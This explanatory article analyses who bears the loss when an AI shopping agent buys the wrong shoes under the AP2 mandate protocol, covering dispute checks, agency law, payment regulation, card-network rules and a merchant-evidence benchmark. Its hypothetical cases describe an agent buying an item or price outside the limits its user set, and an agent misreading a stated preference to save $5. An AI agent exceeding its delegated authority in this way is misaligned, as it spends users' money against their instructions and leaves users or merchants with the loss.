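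## What a mandate proves when the wrong item is bought

In an invented example, a runner tells her shopping agent, "Buy me a pair of Strider shoes in size 9 for up to $120. Red would match my team." A blue pair arrives, priced at $110, and she wants her money back. Her chances of a refund depend largely on what she approved.

| Dispute | What she approved | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Approved cart | A finished checkout for the blue pair | Passed her approval on |
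| Broken limit | An open mandate that lists only the red pair | Bought the blue pair anyway |
| Misread request | An open mandate that lists both pairs | Bought the blue pair because it cost $5 less |

In all three cases the merchant shipped exactly the shoes in its signed checkout, so she can't complain that the parcel held the wrong goods.

### Records and dispute checks

AP2's first specification had a table of six common failures, two of which involved buying the wrong item, such as blue shoes instead of red. If the user approved the cart, the key evidence was the cart with the user's signature. If not, the key evidence was the difference between the user's intent mandate and the cart. The specification presented the table as an outline of how liability could fall, but it listed only evidence and left out who pays. The table was also only a guide, because each payment network writes its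 own liability rules.

The table has no row for a misread request, where the mandate and the cart match each other but not what the runner asked for. The specification's general principles don't help her much. Under them, the signed evidence should determine who bears a loss, usually a user, a merchant or the bank that issued the card. An AI agent should bear it only if one of its "load bearing" decisions was wrong.

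Version 0.2 of AP2 has no liability table. It sets out five checks for whoever decides the dispute:

1. Verify the checkout mandate as the merchant should have done, including every constraint.
2. Compute the digest of the merchant's signed checkout afresh.
3. Confirm that the checkout receipt refers to this closed checkout mandate.
4. Verify the payment mandate using the same checkout digest.
5. Confirm that the payment receipt refers to this closed payment mandate.

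Once all five checks succeed, the mandates can serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw. Read literally, this rule excludes them when the runner most needs them, because the first check fails if her mandate allowed only red and the agent bought blue. A sensible adjudicator would treat that failure as the finding, but AP2 should state this. The fourth check also refers to the payment processor's rules, which require only that the payment credential fit the checkout. The wallet provider's rules include the comparison with the price ceiling, so an adjudicator should rerun that as well.

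AP2 does not cover dispute procedures or how records are kept and retrieved. The runner's bank may have the payment mandate, but under AP2 the checkout mandate comes from the merchant or the shopping agent. Either of them could lose money if the checkout mandate is produced. Neither can alter it undetected, but either could fail to produce it. AP2 suggests that software could one day request the missing record by its transaction identifier.

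UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of the Universal Commerce Protocol, requires the data to be written in a fixed way, so that any party can rebuild the exact bytes the user signed and verify the mandate months after the purchase. This works only if someone has stored the mandate. Visa requires companies to keep order confirmations for agent purchases for 120 days, according to TinyFish's company blog post *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, but a court case can easily take longer.

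### She approved the blue pair

The records here are the closed mandates, the merchant's signed checkout and the receipts. They show that someone used the right key to approve a blue pair for $110. They don't mention the buyer's request for a red pair, because she signed no open mandate and her request stayed in a chat log that the agent's company controls.

She would probably bear the loss unless the shop accepts returns. Her best argument is that the screen didn't make the colour clear, for instance by showing only "Strider, size 9" and a product code. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* allows the trusted surface to be part of the shopping agent's own app, so the company whose agent picked the wrong shoes may also have designed the screen where she approved them. The signature covers the data behind that screen, not a picture of it, so a careful company would keep a copy of what the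 screen displayed.

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 US states have adopted, lets an individual undo a purchase that resulted from her own error if the seller's software gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must notify the seller promptly, return the goods as the seller reasonably instructs, and not have used them. The seller can't exclude this right by contract.

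If the approval screen clearly showed blue shoes, she would have had a chance to correct the error, so the rule probably wouldn't help her. The rule might help if the screen hid the colour, but the merchant would then answer that the screen belonged to her agent's company, and it is unclear whether the rule covers an approval step that a third company runs.

A buyer in the European Union has a much simpler remedy. She has 14 days to return most goods bought online without giving a reason, though she may have to pay the postage.

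### The mandate allowed only the red pair

This time the records support her, because the open checkout mandate lists the product identifier for the red shoes and the merchant's checkout lists a different one. Under AP2, the merchant's software should have refused the order, so the dispute arises only because the merchant skipped the check or ran it incorrectly.

The merchant would probably bear the loss. American courts often rely on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law, when one person acts for another. Under it, a principal is bound if the agent had actual authority, or if the other party reasonably believed the agent had authority because of something the principal said or did. A merchant that held a mandate for red shoes would struggle to show that it reasonably believed the agent could buy blue ones.

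Suppose the agent had instead paid $140 for the red pair. The merchant has a better claim to keep the money because it never needed to see the $120 ceiling. The wallet provider did, but released the payment anyway.

Whoever pays first may try to recover the money from the company that provides the agent. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a New York enforcement attorney said at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. This is one lawyer's opinion and has no legal force.

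Card dispute procedures may also have no place for good evidence. TinyFish found no reason code for agent purchases in the public dispute guides of Visa or Mastercard, and no place in a dispute file for what a mandate contains. The runner's bank would have to use an existing category, such as goods that don't match their description, although the blue shoes do match the merchant's description.

She shouldn't wear them in the meantime, because a principal who knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorised purchase can end up approving it after the fact.

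### The mandate allowed both pairs

In the misread request, every dispute check passes because the open mandate lists both the red and the blue identifiers, the price is below the ceiling, and the agent signed with the right key. The records prove that the buyer authorised either colour. Under version 0.1, she would have signed a prose sentence, which an adjudicator could at least have checked for the word "red", though the agent's paraphrase might have dropped it.

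Section 2.02 of the *Restatement* gives an agent authority to act as it reasonably understands the principal's words and objectives when it decides what to do. If the agent knows what the principal means by her words, that meaning counts. Otherwise, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would interpret them in context, including facts the agent has notice of and its duty of loyalty to the principal.

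"Red would match my team" sounds like a preference, so it was reasonable to treat blue as acceptable if the red pair sold out. It was much less reasonable to buy blue while a red pair was available for $115, within her budget. A human assistant who did that to save $5 would be expected to justify it. If the agent can also read her email, and the team captain has written that runners in any other colour can't start, then the agent has notice that red is a requirement and can't reasonably treat it as a preference.

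The facts that settle the question are therefore in the chat, the email and the agent's reasons for its choice, not in the mandate.

Even if she shows that the agent misread her, two obstacles remain. The *Restatement*'s commentary treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent. Section 2.02 would then apply to the software only by analogy, or to the company behind it if a court decided that the company was acting for her. The merchant also has a strong defence, because it received a mandate she had approved that allowed the blue pair. She is probably bound to the merchant whatever the agent should have understood. She could still bring a claim against the agent's company, but its terms of service may exclude it, and few people sue over $110.

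The error rule for automated transactions fits this case badly. It covers a mistake that an individual makes when dealing with someone else's software, but here the software acting for her made the mistake. She could argue that her own error was approving the list of two colours, but the approval screen let her correct it. The same Act confirms that programs can form a contract with each other without any person reviewing it.

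Where the error rule doesn't apply, the ordinary law of mistake does. It seldom releases a buyer from a mistake that only she made, unless the seller had reason to know about it or enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair. A merchant that sees only two permitted product codes has no reason to suspect a mistake, but it might have if the mandate had also included her words about the team. Sending the buyer's own words along with the fields could therefore give her a legal argument, and it could also make merchants reluctant to receive them.

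### Payment law and card-network rules

Her bank will apply payment rules first, and these depend on how she paid. Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic bank transfers in the United States. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article by the law firm FBT Gibbons, summarises its definition of an unauthorised transfer as one initiated by someone other than the consumer without actual authority. The regulation also requires that the consumer received no benefit, and it excludes transfers by a person to whom she gave the means of access, until she tells the bank to stop them.

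FBT Gibbons, a law firm, gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. The transfer probably counts as authorised, because the consumer gave the agent access and a general task. The same seems true if the agent misread her request. Even if the agent broke a limit she set, she may not have much more protection under Regulation E, since the exclusion depends on the access she gave and not on her instructions. The firm expects purchases that follow the configured rules but don't match the consumer's real expectations to become one of the most important kinds of dispute.

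She has somewhat more protection if she paid by credit card, because US rules let a cardholder dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. She could refuse the parcel, but a claim that the seller didn't deliver as agreed would depend on the merchant's signed checkout, which lists a blue pair.

EU payment law requires strong customer authentication, such as a fingerprint on a registered phone, for most online payments. A rule called dynamic linking ties each authentication to a specific amount and payee, and a change to either makes it invalid. This would stop a $140 charge on an approval for $110, or a payment to another shop. It would not catch the wrong colour, because a red pair and a blue pair at the same price from the same shop look identical to the bank.

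Dynamic linking is also awkward when the user is absent, because she approves "up to $120" before anyone knows the exact amount. Even so, Visa (2026) announced live agent purchases at independent European merchants on 2 July and described them as in line with the region's requirements. EU law also gives the runner some protection if her signature is used as evidence against her, because a bank's record that someone used her payment instrument isn't necessarily enough to prove that she authorised the payment.

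The card networks have begun to write their own rules. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework to 18 April 2026. The framework requires identity checks and a token from Visa's system, according to FBT Gibbons. Mastercard's public transaction rules didn't mention agents at that time. Under Visa's rules, as TinyFish quotes them, the cardholder is responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction".

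Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, says that Visa's zero-liability guarantee also applies to purchases by agents. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Perhaps the guarantee covers purchases that the cardholder never delegated, and the responsibility clause covers those she did. She would then bear the loss if the agent misread her request, but be protected if a thief ran the agent. If the agent broke a limit she had set, either rule could apply, since she delegated a purchase but not this one.

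Visa's rules also define an "Agentic Payment Provider", which supplies the token and the context of the user's instructions. This company knows the most about why the agent chose blue, but TinyFish's *Four Stories About the Same Purchase* notes that it has no role in authorising, clearing or settling the payment.

Banks have been protecting themselves. On 13 November, PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase was blocking agents from shopping with card details that customers give them. Eleven days later, PYMNTS published *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026), whose title gives the bank's position.

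Regulators have mostly described the problem so far. Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026), a second-hand scan of the news, lists the Bank of England, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the International Monetary Fund among those that have pointed to gaps. It also reports that Bank of England staff asked whether a central authority should mandate agent identity. That would help show which agent bought the shoes, but not who pays for them. Worldpay's *Agentic Commerce Liability Is Still Being Written* describes the split of liability between merchant, card issuer and agent platform as largely unresolved in disputes that go beyond plain fraud.

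All of this assumes that the agent pays by card or from a bank account. If it pays in stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar, the runner may have no chargeback. FBT Gibbons gives the example of x402, a protocol for automatic stablecoin payments that settles immediately and gives consumers no right to reverse a payment.

### What the merchant's page showed

A dispute can also depend on what the agent read before it bought. If the listing called the blue pair "team red edition", the merchant caused the error, but a mandate doesn't preserve the listing. The October 2026 benchmark *Get In, Decide, Prove* tests a merchant's website against a concrete order. It checks whether an agent can reach the offer, decide from the published terms whether the offer satisfies the order, and later prove what those terms were.

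The team fully assessed four large merchants, using seven criteria for each order. The criteria included the exact item, the total price, the refund terms and a channel for complaints. A criterion was "determinate" if the merchant's own pages settled it.

| Merchant | Criteria settled, out of 7 | Examples of what stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 6 | Two policy pages disagreed about the refund |
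| Resort | 6 | The nightly rate didn't mention tax |
| Hotel | 5 | The cancellation terms came only with the booking confirmation |
| Subscription with hardware | 3 | Hardware price, shipping and tax |

None of the four published enough to confirm that its offer met the order. The resort's cancellation rule was clear enough for an agent to reject the offer without knowing the total. These ratings are tentative because one AI assistant, which had also helped write the criteria, made all of them.

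The benchmark also scores each site on twenty measures and handles missing evidence openly. Let L be the weighted share of tests that the merchant passed and C the share that the evaluators could decide either way. The observed score is

S = 100 L / C,

and the score with complete evidence must lie between 100 L and 100 (L + 1 − C). The hotel and the subscription service both scored 50 with software that identified itself as automated. For the hotel, C was only 0.15, because a barrier hid most pages, and its range ran from 7.5 to 92.5. For the subscription service, C was 0.90 and the range was 45 to 55.

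A larger test used fixed rules, without a language model, to assess 330 online shops. The order was for one item costing no more than 25% above the displayed price, with delivery within 10 days and returns within 14. The team could rank 115 shops (35%). The main problem was the full price. With the simpler of two programs, the pages didn't establish the full price at 178 shops, because of tax at 137 and shipping at 41. At another 134, the evidence didn't allow a verdict.

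Those failures are probably somewhat overstated. When an AI model rechecked a sample of 192 verdicts on prices, delivery and returns, its results matched 62% of them. Most of the mismatches were terms that the rules had failed but the page apparently did state. The benchmark's developers also work for a company that sells merchant assessment, and they got two of their three lists of shops from a commercial partner.

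Their grading of evidence is useful whatever the exact rates. Applied to the shoes, it looks like this:

| Record | What it can support |
|---|---|
| The agent's own log | The agent reports that it saw a certain listing |
| The merchant's signed checkout | The merchant committed to a blue pair for $110 |
| A capture of the page by an independent witness | The merchant displayed these words at this time |
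| The payment processor's record | This merchant received $110 at this time |
| A carrier's scan | A parcel arrived on this date |

At the four merchants, the agent's own log was the only evidence of the terms before the purchase. AP2's signed checkout would add the record in the second row at merchants that adopt it. But *Get In, Decide, Prove* points out, citing Louck, Dvir and Stulman's attack study, that such records don't show that the signed cart matched the person's request. The records in the other rows don't show this either.

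### Whom the signature protects

Merchants have good reason to want mandates, because some customers deny ordering shoes they have already worn for a month. The first row of AP2's old table, "First-Party Misuse", covers this problem. A merchant's usual evidence includes the device, its internet address and a delivery record. Evidora argues that when software places the order, the bank instead needs to know whether a person delegated the purchase, when, and within what limits. A mandate shows all of that, so a customer who lies about it will usually lose the dispute.

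An accurate mandate protects the runner as well, since one that lists only red proves that the agent went too far.

If the mandate is wrong, the same signature counts against her. She may not have understood that two product codes meant two colours, and people in Yan's study often approved actions they hadn't asked for. tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026), a personal blog post, predicts that liability disputes will concentrate in this gap between what a cart proves and what the user meant. Courts often interpret unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them. That might help her against the agent's company, although the list of codes is wrong rather than unclear. It wouldn't help against the merchant, which didn't write the mandate.

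The agent's company seems the best party to bear the loss from a misread request. It drafted the mandate's fields, it can see why the agent chose blue, and it can fix the same error for every other customer. But a customer who finds the blue shoes uncomfortable can easily claim to have meant red, so the company would also pay for changes of mind.

Better records would reduce that problem. tianpan.co recommends logging each step from the instruction to the cart, but a log that only the company keeps is the weakest kind of evidence in the benchmark's grading. The runner's device could instead sign her message, "Red would match my team", when she sends it, before anyone knows which shoes will arrive.
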